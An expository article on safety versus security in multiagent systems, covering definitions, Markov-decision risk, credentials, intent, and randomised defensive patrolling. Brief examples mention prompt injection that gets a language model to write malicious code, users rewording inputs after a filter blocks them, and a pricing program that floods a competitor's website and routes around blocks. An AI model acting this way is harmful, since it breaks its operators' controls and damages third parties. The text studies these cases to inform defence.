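# Safety and security in multiagent systems: threats from other agents and threats from everything else

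## Two kinds of threat to an agent's goals

Research on safety and security in multiagent systems covers what can go wrong when autonomous programs and robots operate alongside others, and how to build them so that they still reach their goals. It draws on artificial intelligence and computer security.

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Examples include a warehouse robot that plans its own route and a program that buys and sells shares. The goals come from the agent's principal, the person or organisation that wants the shelves full or the portfolio to grow. A designer translates what the principal wants into a form the machine can use, such as a place to reach or a total reward to maximise.

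A multiagent system consists of several agents that affect one another, by messages or through a shared environment. Two warehouse robots that never exchange a message still form one if either can block the other's aisle. The agents may cooperate, compete, or do both. Some writers use the term more narrowly. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, describes multiagent systems in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) as autonomous agents that coordinate towards shared or distributed goals. This description excludes a stranger with whom an agent negotiates. The guide warns that such coordination adds complexity and new points of attack.

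A threat is anything that could keep an agent or a system from reaching its goals. Standards bodies use the word more broadly than everyday speech, where it suggests malice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary of terms from its security publications. Its entry for *threat* lists some twenty variants, most of which begin with "any circumstance or event" that could do harm. Its entry for *threat source* covers both a person who sets out to exploit a weakness, such as a burglar, and a situation that may trigger the weakness by accident, such as a burst pipe.

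### The definition and the workshops behind it

Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues (2009) divide threats to a system's goals into two kinds in the preface to *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*, a volume of workshop papers they edited. They define a system's security as its ability to deal with threats "intentionally caused by other intelligent agents" or systems, and its safety as its ability to deal with "any other threats to its goals".

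A threat is therefore a matter of security if another agent or system causes it on purpose, and a matter of safety otherwise. A dust storm is a safety threat because no other agent or system causes it. If a colleague's robot backs into yours because its rear sensor has failed, the collision is also a matter of safety, because the other robot didn't cause it on purpose.

An agent's goals can face threats from hazards and opponents. A hazard is a source of harm that nobody intends, while an opponent is another agent that intends an outcome contrary to those goals. Security is the ability to deal with opponents, and safety is mostly the ability to deal with hazards. A system can have each ability to a greater or lesser degree, and may be good at one but poor at the other.

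Both halves of the definition measure threats against the system's own goals. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian but still delivers the parcel on time, the accident threatens the robot's goals only if its designers made avoiding injury one of them. The editors plainly had such harm in mind, since the preface opens with financial loss, lost data and injury to people as reasons to care, but the definition covers it only when it affects the system's goals. Other fields draw the line differently, often according to who or what gets hurt.

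The volume came out of SASEMAS, a series of workshops held annually from 2004 to 2006 alongside AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. At the first, in New York, *Applying Security Standards to Multi Agent Systems* (Kroll-Peters, 2004) reported on the certification of a multiagent framework called JIAC IV under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. By the third, in Hakodate, Japan, the conference also had several workshops on trust, secure negotiation and privacy. But SASEMAS was unusual in covering both hazards and opponents. Of the roughly thirty events in AAMAS's *Workshop Programs* (2006), it was the only one with "safety" in its title.

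The subjects ranged from defining safety and security, for a single agent or a whole system, to verifying that a finished system has them. Barley and colleagues grouped the volume's 22 papers under five headings: methods for high-assurance systems, prevention of and response to harm, stochastic approaches to predictability, human-computer interaction, and self-protection. The applications included medical software, an autonomous spacecraft, rescue teams and mobile commerce.

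### A rover and a buying agent

The preface motivates the definition with two kinds of system. NASA had proposed missions in which agents in space or on other planets would reason on their own about dangers to themselves and to the mission. Industry wanted agents that could look for new suppliers and negotiate contracts with them, at least partly without human help. The editors add that such agents may have to learn for themselves which parts of a poorly understood environment are dangerous.

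Suppose a rover is collecting rock samples on Mars and has to bring them back to its lander. A radio signal can take twenty minutes to reach Earth, so the rover cannot ask for advice at every boulder. Nobody has driven on this ground before, so the rover must use what it sees, and maps from a second, scouting rover, to learn where it can drive and where it would sink or fall.

Suppose also that a paint manufacturer uses a buying agent to find a new source of solvent. The agent finds a supplier the manufacturer has never dealt with. Before quoting a price, the supplier wants proof that the buyer may lawfully handle the solvent and can pay for it. The buying agent holds a licence, a trade registration and a statement from the manufacturer's bank. It must show enough of this to get the deal without giving away information the manufacturer would rather keep private.

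| Agent | Threat | Cause | Matter of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | A hard crust hides loose sand, and the wheels sink | The ground | Safety |
| Rover | The scouting rover's camera has a fault, so its map shows a sand trap as firm ground | Another agent, by mistake | Safety |
| Rover | An intruder on the radio link sends a map with the same false mark, in order to strand the rover | Another agent, on purpose | Security |
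| Buying agent | A fraudster poses as a supplier and pockets the deposit | Another agent, on purpose | Security |
| Buying agent | A genuine supplier demands the bank's statement, which it does not need, to find out how high a price the buyer can bear | Another agent, on purpose | Security |
| Buying agent | The solvent licence expires overnight, and the supplier breaks off the talks | The calendar, and an oversight at the manufacturer | Safety |

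The two false maps could be identical bit for bit. They differ in the message's history and the purpose behind it, neither of which the rover observes.

The supplier that wants to see the bank statement is a similar case. It breaks no law, and it shares one of the buying agent's aims because it wants to sell the solvent. But it is an opponent on price, because it intends an outcome that the buyer's principal wants to avoid. Suppose instead that the supplier's software demands a bank statement from every customer because a programmer once copied the list of requirements from another form. The buying agent receives the same request and runs the same risk of revealing its limit, but this is a safety threat rather than a security threat because nobody intends the harm.

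Whether a threat comes from another agent also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. To the rover, the scout with the faulty camera is another agent, but the mission controllers are responsible for both machines, so to them the scout's bad map is an internal fault. Either way, it is a safety problem because nobody intended the error.

### Markov decision processes, policies and fatal states

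To define safe driving for a rover precisely, researchers need a model of a machine that makes a series of choices without being sure of their results. They usually use a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, a number that measures how good or bad each step is.

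The rover is at the rim of a crater, with the lander in sight on the far side of a slope. It can either drive down the slope or go around by the plain. Driving down the slope reduces its reward by 1 unit for battery use. The rover then reaches the lander with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it slides to the crater floor and never gets out. Going around by the plain reduces its reward by 4 units, but the probability of losing the rover is only 0.01. Reaching the lander adds 10 units.

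"Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the example, the chance of a slide is 0.1 however the rover reached the rim. If worn wheels make a slide more likely, the modeller has to include wear in the state, so that "at the rim with good wheels" and "at the rim with worn wheels" are separate states with different odds of a slide.

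A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. For example, "at the rim, take the slope" is a policy. The standard way to compare policies is by their average total reward, which is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 for the slope and 0.99 × 10 − 4 = 5.9 for the plain. A rover that maximises expected reward will take the slope, and it will end up on the crater floor one time in ten.

The crater floor is a fatal state, meaning a catastrophe that nothing the rover does afterwards can undo. The literature has several names for this idea. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) uses the term "error states" for states in which the agent's control of the process ends, and gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement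 Learning* (2014) gives car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples. Error states can also be much milder. In Geibel and Wysotzki's main application, an error state occurs when the level or chemical concentration in a feed tank leaves the permitted range.

There is a rival approach that does without a list of bad states. As *Safe Exploration* reports, Hans and colleagues treated a step as fatal whenever its reward fell below a set threshold. That is convenient if the rewards already reflect every disaster, but it ties the notion of danger to the notion of profit, and Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to keep them apart. They define the risk of a state x under a policy π as the probability that an agent which starts in x and follows π ever enters an error state:

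ρ^π(x) = P(x_i is an error state for some i | x_0 = x)

At the rim, the risk is 0.1 under the policy that takes the slope and 0.01 under the policy that goes round.

Attaching a large negative reward to the crater floor works up to a point. With a penalty of 20, the slope still scores higher than the plain, by 6 to 5.7. With a penalty of 30, the plain wins by 5.6 to 5. But if the battery ages and all driving costs double, the rover takes the slope again despite the penalty of 30, by 4 to 1.6, although the slope is no less dangerous than before. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer doesn't learn from a penalty how large the risk actually is. They also think it inappropriate to combine an explosion and the plant's yield in a single reward when human lives are at stake. They prefer to set a limit on the risk and look for the policy with the highest reward within that limit. A limit of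 0.05 rules out the slope, whatever the state of the battery.

Risk in this sense also differs from variability, which is what the word often means in finance. A rover that drove straight into the crater every time would always fail, but its results would not vary. In a small grid-world problem, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy of heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one of heading for the goal.

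A state is dangerous if the chance of reaching a fatal state from it exceeds the set limit. That chance depends on the rover's policy as well as its location. With a limit of 0.05, the rim is dangerous if the policy is to drive down the slope, but acceptable if the policy is to go round. Once the rover is halfway down and its wheels are sliding, changing the policy may no longer help. A state from which no policy can avoid a fatal state is a dead end, so the rover has to recognise the danger before it reaches one.

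### Credentials

The buying agent, by contrast, can predict fairly well what will happen if it sends its licence to the supplier's address, but it has no reason to trust whoever reads it. Most computer systems recognise people by an account that somebody set up beforehand, and two companies that have never met have no such account. A name would not help much either, because the supplier needs to know a property of the buyer, such as whether it has permission to handle solvents.

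A credential is a digitally signed statement by an issuer about its holder, an electronic version of a licence or membership card. For example, a licensing office might certify that the paint manufacturer may store up to 5,000 litres of solvent. The office signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the manufacturer changes 5,000 to 50,000, the check fails. The credential also contains the manufacturer's own public key. The buying agent can use the corresponding private key to show that the licence is its own and not one copied from someone else, without involving the licensing office.

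Winsborough and Li (2006) list attributes that credentials document, such as roles in an organisation, rights to use particular resources, licences, degrees and age. They point out that some attributes, such as financial or medical status, are sensitive and need protection. The buying agent can disclose its trade registration without harm, since anyone can look it up, but the bank's statement is sensitive because it contains financial information.

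A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show whether the issuer is trustworthy, and it gives the holder no control over what the recipient does next. Once the supplier has read the bank's statement, the buying agent cannot take it back. *Automated Trust Negotiation*, by Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, therefore treats the exchange of sensitive credentials between strangers as a separate problem in which each side needs a strategy. The supplier has secrets too, perhaps a certificate that names its largest customer, and may be just as unwilling to disclose them first.

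## Where the line between safety and security runs

Barley and colleagues sort threats by whether another agent causes them on purpose. Other engineers draw the line between "safety" and "security" differently, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) don't agree among themselves. So "security" can mean protection from burglars in one document and from lightning in another.

### Intent, direction, or both

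Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, also distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. A language model has a safety problem if gaps in its training data lead it to give wrong medical advice, and a security problem if an attacker plants instructions in its input that get it to write malicious code.

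Lin and colleagues present intent as the fundamental distinction between safety and security, but their definitions also differ in what is harmed. They define safety in terms of harm to the people and institutions around the system, and security in terms of harm to the system itself. They can therefore describe the hijacking of a self-driving car as a security breach and the crash that follows as a safety failure, even if the hijacker wanted the crash. Barley and colleagues would treat both the hijacking and the intended crash as security matters.

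A second approach separates safety from security only by the direction of harm. On this view, safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), attributes the view to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify trust in critical systems. The delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian and still arrives on time has a safety problem because it harmed its surroundings, whether or not its designers listed injury among the things to avoid. But taken literally, the same view makes a lightning strike on a data centre a security event. Zhao calls it "not a complete definition" and, in a fuller account of security, speaks of attacks, misuse and adversarial behaviour, which makes intent part of the distinction again.

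*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) uses both criteria at once. SEMA is named for its two axes, system–environment and malicious–accidental. The first axis records where a harm starts and where it lands, and the second records whether somebody intends it. Each profession can use the resulting grid to mark what it already means by "safety" and "security", as the framework doesn't prescribe definitions. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the terms' meanings in the power grid, nuclear power, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

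Such a misunderstanding can arise over the power grid. Electrical engineers call a grid secure if it can lose a line or a generator without collapsing, whether the cause is sabotage or a falling tree. A network specialist takes the same word to mean protected from intruders. The two could agree that a substation is secure and each be wrong about what the other has checked. The phrase "accidental harm from the environment to the system" is clumsier, but both would understand it the same way.

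Some engineers use "security" more broadly still. SEBoK's *System Security*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, extends the term to conditions inside the system caused by missing requirements or programming errors. It concludes that security has the same scope as systems engineering.

### The two words in AI

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers also disagree about how safety and security relate. Some treat security problems as part of safety, while at least one writer from the security community treats safety as part of security. A US National Science Foundation funding programme for safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language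 model, and none of the five concerned attacks on AI.

They worry about how lawmakers will read such documents. Researchers may call for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attackers, while officials used to the narrower sense may write rules that leave attackers out. Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. The regulator already had a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. International talks are harder still because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao*, a word from public protection, for security.

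Zhao recounts that the British government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, and on 14 February 2025 announced that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute, with an emphasis on national security and criminal misuse. Whether the new name fits depends on the definition of security. A criminal who gets a model to help with a cyberattack acts on purpose, which makes this a security matter if the distinction rests on intent. It is a safety matter if the distinction rests on the direction of harm, because the harm goes from the model out into the world. Under the workshop definition it may be neither, unless the model's designers made refusing such requests one of its goals.

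### Six cases

Suppose a courier company runs a delivery robot in a town where other firms also have robots. The table sorts six threats to the company's business. "The system" means the robot and the company, and "inward" means that the harm goes from the environment to the system.

| Threat | By intent | By direction | By both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm floods the street | Safety | Security | Accidental, inward |
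| A thief takes a parcel from the robot | Security | Security | Malicious, inward |
| A rival courier wins the company's main contract with a lower price | Disputed | Security, if a lost contract counts as harm | Inward, but neither malicious nor accidental |
| A careless street-cleaning robot stops across a narrow road and blocks it | Safety | Security | Accidental, inward |
| An intruder hijacks the cleaning robot and uses it to block the road, in order to stop the courier robot | Security | Security | Malicious, inward |
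| A traffic robot passes on a false report, which it believes, that a bridge is closed | Depends on how the report came to be false | Security | Inward, and malicious or accidental depending on the report's origin |

If the line is drawn by the direction of harm, all six threats are matters of security for the courier company, because each comes from outside it. The blocked road is a matter of safety for the firm that owns the careless cleaning robot, because its machine is harming others. Whenever one agent harms another, the same harm is a safety matter for the agent that causes it and a security matter for the agent that suffers it. Direction is useful for deciding which firm should fix its machine, but it doesn't help the courier company distinguish a storm from a thief, since both threaten it from outside.

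The two definitions based on intent classify the fair rival differently. Under the workshop definition, the rival is a security threat, because it is another agent that has deliberately taken the contract, and the wording makes no exception for fair play. Under Lin and colleagues' definition it is not, because an honest bid doesn't attack anyone's data, algorithms or operations. The workshop reading makes some sense, because the courier company has the same reason to hide its next bid from an honest rival as the buying agent had to hide its price limit from an honest supplier.

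### What "intentionally" requires

In the last two rows of the table, a machine does harm for somebody else or by mistake. Sorting these rows by intent requires a definition of intent that applies to machines. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent using only an agent's options, beliefs and preferences. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action when some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

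In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the money were certain to come anyway, so he intends to get the money. He knows that the fire will destroy the car, but he doesn't intend that, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

In simplified notation, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes in a set Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

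EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. EU is expected utility, the average total of whatever the agent values. The second condition excludes Alice's car. Guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also keep Bob from lighting the fire, but the money is enough by itself.

The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which it is needed, so that an agent cannot intend what would have happened anyway. This fixes a fault in the account Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) gave in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, where an agent that means to influence something intends the best result it considers possible. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a video recommender that earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running. On the earlier account,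 the recommender intends the user to fall asleep, though it has no influence over that.

The intruder could have hijacked the cleaning robot in at least three ways.

1. He changes its goal. Stopping the courier robot is now worth 10 units to the cleaning robot, and the drive costs 1, so blocking the road yields 9 and staying in the depot 0. If the courier robot were certain to stop anyway, staying in the depot would yield 10. The cleaning robot therefore intends to stop the courier robot.
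2. He leaves its goal alone and sends it a false report of a spill on the road. Cleaning up a spill is worth 10 units, the drive costs 1, and the courier robot's delay is worth nothing. If the courier robot were certain to stop anyway, staying in the depot would still yield 0, against the 9 that the cleaning robot expects from going. It intends to clean up a spill and has no intention of stopping anyone.
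3. He overrides its motors. The robot now has no choice, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least two to choose from. They add that a person with a gun to his head is a harder case, because the answer depends on whether the modeller lists refusal among his options.

A passer-by sees the same robot across the same road each time. To apply the definition, he would need to know what the robot values, what it expects its actions to lead to, and what else it could have done.

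The intruder, however, intends to stop the courier robot in all three versions. The workshop definition doesn't specify whether the intention must belong to the agent nearest to the harm or can belong to one further back in the chain of causes. If only the nearest agent counted, an attacker could turn a security threat into a safety threat by tricking another agent into causing the harm. It makes more sense to count an intention anywhere in the chain. The traffic robot's false report is then a security threat if somebody planted it to delay the courier, and a safety threat if it began with a broken sensor.

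Side effects are harder to classify. Suppose a burglar jams every radio signal in a street to silence a shop's alarm, and a courier robot loses contact with its depot. He knows this will happen and doesn't care. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he doesn't intend the loss of contact, so the jamming is a safety threat to the courier. They also describe a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody wants. Under that notion, the jamming is a security threat. The word "intentionally" could have either meaning.

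The answer can also depend on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley on to a loop of track, where it hits one man and so stops before it reaches five others. The person at the lever intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Similarly, the rival courier intends the company's loss if the model treats "the rival wins" and "the company loses" as a single outcome. If the model separates them, the rival doesn't intend the loss, because the loss would be worth nothing to it if the contract went to a third firm.

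### A test from behaviour

Ward and colleagues propose a second test for observers who cannot see an agent's beliefs and preferences. The observer brings about the suspected outcome by other means and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If the agent does, it intended that outcome.

They apply the test to an agent that had learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. They also apply the test to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which they instructed to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

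The two tests provably agree for an agent that always finds the best policy, however its circumstances change, and departs from its default only when it gains from the change. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, and the intervention itself can give misleading results. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have connected the text with an explosive until the user named it, or that the mention may have changed how much weight it gave to being harmless.

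The courier company could test the cleaning robot by halting its own robot at the depot and making sure that everyone knows. In the first version, the cleaning robot has nothing left to gain, so it goes home. In the second, it keeps looking for the spill. In the third, the intruder has what he wanted and may drive the cleaning robot away, so its movements reveal his intention even though the robot has none of its own. But an intruder who suspects a test can leave the robot where it is.

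### Adaptation instead of intent

If observers have to judge by changes in behaviour, perhaps the definition should refer to those changes instead of intent. A threat would then be a matter of security if it adapts to the defence, and of safety if it doesn't. For example, a thief may follow the courier company when it moves its route to higher ground, but where the flood occurs doesn't depend on the route.

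Two works supply premises for this proposal, though neither makes it. Qi and colleagues observe that accidental risks stay fairly stable once they are identified, whereas attackers keep changing their methods. According to *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), engineers expect hazards to behave within certain parameters, while an intelligent adversary can act outside the limits the designers considered. This difference also makes different defences necessary. A checksum, a number computed from a message, reveals random damage, but as Lin and colleagues note, an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match.

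The proposal would also settle some cases where motives are unclear. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area of users who feed hostile inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. It is hard to tell whether these users intend harm, but easy to check whether they reword an input after a filter blocks it. Similarly, a firm's pricing program might learn by trial and error that the firm sells more after the program floods a competitor's website with requests. Nobody at the firm intended this, but the program finds another route each time the competitor blocks the requests, so the competitor would be unwise to treat it as an ordinary fault.

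Harmless agents adapt too. When a road closes, drivers take the next one and jam it, and the courier robot's own teammates adjust to its movements all day. The criterion therefore has to be narrower to exclude them, counting only changes that restore the harm after a defence has removed it. Ward and colleagues test for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent stops trying. The defender does nearly the reverse, preventing the outcome and seeing whether the agent tries something else. By either test, the pricing program probably intends to slow its competitor down, whatever its owners intended. The proposal has then replaced a psychological idea of intention with a behavioural one, which is a smaller change than dropping intention.

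Some deliberate attacks never adapt once they have begun. A thief may strike once and leave town, and a malicious program may run the same code for years after its author has lost interest. The program's author adapted before the attack, by choosing code with the defences of the day in mind, but a defender has to ask about the author's aims to find that out. Even when a threat does adapt during an attack, the first attack can look exactly like an accident until the defender has changed something and the threat has responded.

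These objections are good reasons to keep intent in the definition and to treat adaptation as evidence of it. They also suggest how to classify the burglar with the jammer. If the company gives its robot a second radio on a frequency the alarm doesn't use, the burglar has no reason to jam that one too. The company can plan for him as it plans for bad weather, so the narrower sense of "intentionally", which makes him a safety threat, is more useful here.

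## Defending against chance and against an opponent

Unlike a storm, an opponent can adapt to a defence, so how often an opponent attacks a place depends on how well the place is defended. The best defence against chance can therefore be a poor defence against an opponent.

### Noise and forgery

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that may change in transit. Suppose a scout sends a rover the grid reference 3, 7, 5 and adds a checksum, the last digit of the sum, which is 5. If static turns the 7 into a 1, the sum becomes 9, which doesn't match the checksum, so the rover discards the message. The rover will still accept about one randomly garbled message in ten because the checksum happens to match. Lin and colleagues' own example uses a cyclic redundancy check, a more elaborate checksum that misses far fewer errors.

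An intruder who wants the rover at 3, 1, 5 changes the 7 to a 1 and the checksum to 9. His forgery passes the check every time. A longer checksum wouldn't stop him, because anyone can compute it.

The remedy is a message authentication code, a number computed from the message and a secret key that only the scout and the rover hold. The intruder can still change the message, but without the key he can only guess the matching code. Random damage also makes the code fail, so it protects the rover from static as well, though the scout and the rover must keep the key secret. The code can't detect a map that was already wrong when the scout sent it, for example because of a faulty camera.

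### A guard with two sites

The key works because the intruder doesn't know it. An agent can also keep its next move secret by choosing it at random.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two sites each night, and a fire breaks out at one of them every night. If he is there, he prevents any loss; if not, the fire causes a loss of 10 at site A or 4 at site B. If the fires are accidental, with 30% at A and 70% at B, always guarding A leaves an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and always guarding B leaves 0.3 × 10 = 3. Switching between the sites would only average these two losses, so the guard should always stay at A.

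Now suppose an arsonist sets the fires. He has watched for weeks and knows that the guard is always at A, so he strikes B and the loss is 4 every night. The guard can respond by choosing A with probability p and B otherwise. The arsonist may learn p, but he doesn't know tonight's choice. A fire at A then costs 10(1 − p) on average, and a fire at B costs 4p. Raising p reduces the loss at A and increases it at B, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal:

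10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14 = 5/7

The expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever site he strikes.

| The guard's rule | Expected loss to accidents | Expected loss to an arsonist who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| Always B | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| A with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| A or B on the toss of a fair coin | 2.90 | 5.00 |

Randomising with the right odds raises the guard's expected loss against accidents by 0.06 and lowers it against the arsonist by 1.14. Using the wrong odds, as in the coin toss, can be worse than not randomising.

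A rule that makes the worst expected loss as small as possible is called a minimax strategy. The arsonist can make the same calculation from his side. If he strikes A with probability 2/7, the expected loss is 20/7 wherever the guard stands, so the guard cannot do better than 20/7 against a careful arsonist. John von Neumann proved that the two calculations always meet in this way when one side's loss is the other's gain. If L is the table of losses, p the guard's probabilities and q the arsonist's, then

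min over p of max over q of pᵀLq = max over q of min over p of pᵀLq

Randomising adds little expected loss in this example because accidents happen to strike A 30% of the time, which is close to the arsonist's 2/7. If 90% of accidents were at A, always guarding A would reduce the expected loss from accidents to 0.4, compared with 2.86 under the 5/7 rule. The guard would then have to consider how likely an arsonist is, and estimating that from evidence is a separate problem. The 5/7 rule is the better choice when the probability of an arsonist exceeds 1 in 21 if 30% of accidents are at A, or about 68% if 90% are.

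The arsonist must also be unable to see where the guard is on the night. If he can, he will strike the unguarded site, so the guard does best to stand at A.

### Randomness with a floor under the reward

The guard knew what he could lose at each site, but in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) consider agents that don't know what their opponent wants or can do. Their main example is a pilotless aircraft watching over a region in a humanitarian crisis, where somebody may want to attack food convoys, refugees or the aircraft itself. They assume the worst case, in which the opponent knows the aircraft's policy and current state, and only its random choice of action is hidden from him.

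They start from the usual way of finding the best policy in a Markov decision process. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, r(s,a) the reward for doing so, p(s,a,j) the probability that this leads to state j, and α_j the number of times the process starts in j. The planner maximises

Σ_s Σ_a r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to x(s,a) ≥ 0 and, for every state j,

Σ_a x(j,a) = α_j + Σ_s Σ_a p(s,a,j) x(s,a)

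The constraint makes the number of visits to a state equal the number of starts there plus the number of arrivals. The policy π(s,a) is the share of visits to s on which the agent takes action a. The solution assigns one action to each state, so an opponent who knows the policy can predict every move.

Paruchuri and colleagues measure unpredictability by entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i for a set of options with probabilities p_i. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when one option is certain, 1 for a fair coin, and 2 for four equally likely options. The guard's 5/7 rule has an entropy of 0.86. For a whole policy, they add up the entropy in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits it:

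H_W(x) = −(1 / Σ_j α_j) Σ_s Σ_a x(s,a) log π(s,a)

They then maximise H_W instead of the reward, keep the constraints on visits, and add a floor on the expected reward, Σ_s Σ_a r(s,a) x(s,a) ≥ E_min. The aircraft flies as unpredictably as it can while still surveying enough ground.

This problem is hard to solve because H_W is neither convex nor concave, so a solver has no guarantee of finding the best answer in reasonable time. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore offer two faster methods. One, called CRLP, mixes the best policy's visits x* with those of a highly random policy, x̄:

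x_β = (1 − β)x* + βx̄, where β = (E* − E_min) / (E* − Ē)

E* and Ē are the expected rewards of the two policies. If the best policy earns 10, the random one 4, and the floor is 7, then β is one half. But the mixture has to visit every state at least β times as often as the random policy does, including states that aren't worth visiting. The other method, BRLP, sets a minimum probability for each action only in the states the agent does visit, and finds the right β by repeatedly halving the range.

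They tried the methods on ten randomly generated surveillance problems with 28 to 40 states each. If the aircraft could give up half its maximum reward, every method except CRLP reached the highest possible entropy, 8.89. If it could give up none, the policy was deterministic. BRLP was about seven times faster than the exact formulation, which achieved only about 10% more entropy. CRLP was four times faster than BRLP, but its entropy was about 18% lower.

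In another experiment, a simulated opponent who knew the policy asked yes-or-no questions to find out which action the aircraft was taking. At an entropy of 8, the opponent needed about nine questions on average, counted over all the states. This is unsurprising because entropy is a lower bound on the average number of such questions. The experiment measured how hard the aircraft was to predict, but did not measure how much harm an opponent could do with a lucky guess.

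If the guard, for example, accepts an expected loss of 2.9 to accidents and maximises entropy within that limit, he will toss a fair coin every night and lose 5 to an arsonist who knows which site is worth more. Entropy treats all of an agent's actions alike, which is reasonable when the agent knows nothing about the stakes but wastes any knowledge it has. Paruchuri and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a designer drop the demand for randomness in states where the designer knows an opponent cannot attack.

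### Random choices in a team

Randomising is harder for a team, because its members can surprise one another as well as the opponent. Suppose two aircraft should fly together, north half the time and south the other half. If each tosses its own coin, each will still fly north half the time, but they will go different ways on half their flights.

In their conference paper, Paruchuri and colleagues test this on two aircraft that must clear a landmine from a convoy's route without communicating. The mine is on the left or the right, and each aircraft has an unreliable sensor for detecting which. They destroy the mine only if both fire at the correct side at the same moment, and firing at different sides damages the road. The planning method, Rolling Down Randomization, begins with a good deterministic plan for the pair. It then randomises one aircraft's policy while holding the other's fixed,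 and alternates between the two, giving up a little of the team's reward at each turn. The method therefore accounts for the randomness in one aircraft's policy when it randomises the other's.

Over three time steps, the pair reached an entropy of 1.06 when it had to keep 90% of its maximum reward, and 3.62 when it had to keep only half. Unlike the single aircraft, the pair could not reach the highest possible entropy even at half reward, because of mistakes between the partners. In one instance, reducing the penalty for these mistakes to a twelfth raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53, while the pair still had to keep 70% of its maximum reward.

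If the aircraft can communicate, one can choose at random and tell the other. The group's chapter in Barley and colleagues' volume, *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security in Multiagent Systems*, deals with teams that can do this only sometimes or not at all. A closely related workshop paper, *Increasing Security through Communication and Policy Randomization in Multiagent Systems*, sets out the method. The planner splits each joint move into two steps: one aircraft picks its action and decides whether to use bandwidth to announce it, and then the other picks. If the first does not announce its action, the second must use the same probabilities whatever that action was, since it cannot know. Maximising entropy already makes the planning problem non-linear, and this requirement adds non-convex constraints.

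In their example, with the reward floor set at 7, the highest entropy was 1.36 without messages and 1.81 with an average message budget of 6. These figures depend on the opponent being unable to read the messages or tell whether one has been sent. A shared source of random numbers would also solve the problem. The aircraft could carry identical lists of coin tosses from the ground, although an opponent who captured one aircraft could then read the other's plans.

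### Games against an opponent with motives

Security services usually know something about the people they are guarding against. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007) use that knowledge in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*. In their model, the defender commits to a probability for each of its possible actions, and an adversary observes these probabilities before choosing where to strike. The defender doesn't know which of several kinds of adversary will come, but has an estimate of how likely each is and what each wants. Researchers call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game, or a security game when it is applied to guarding and patrolling.

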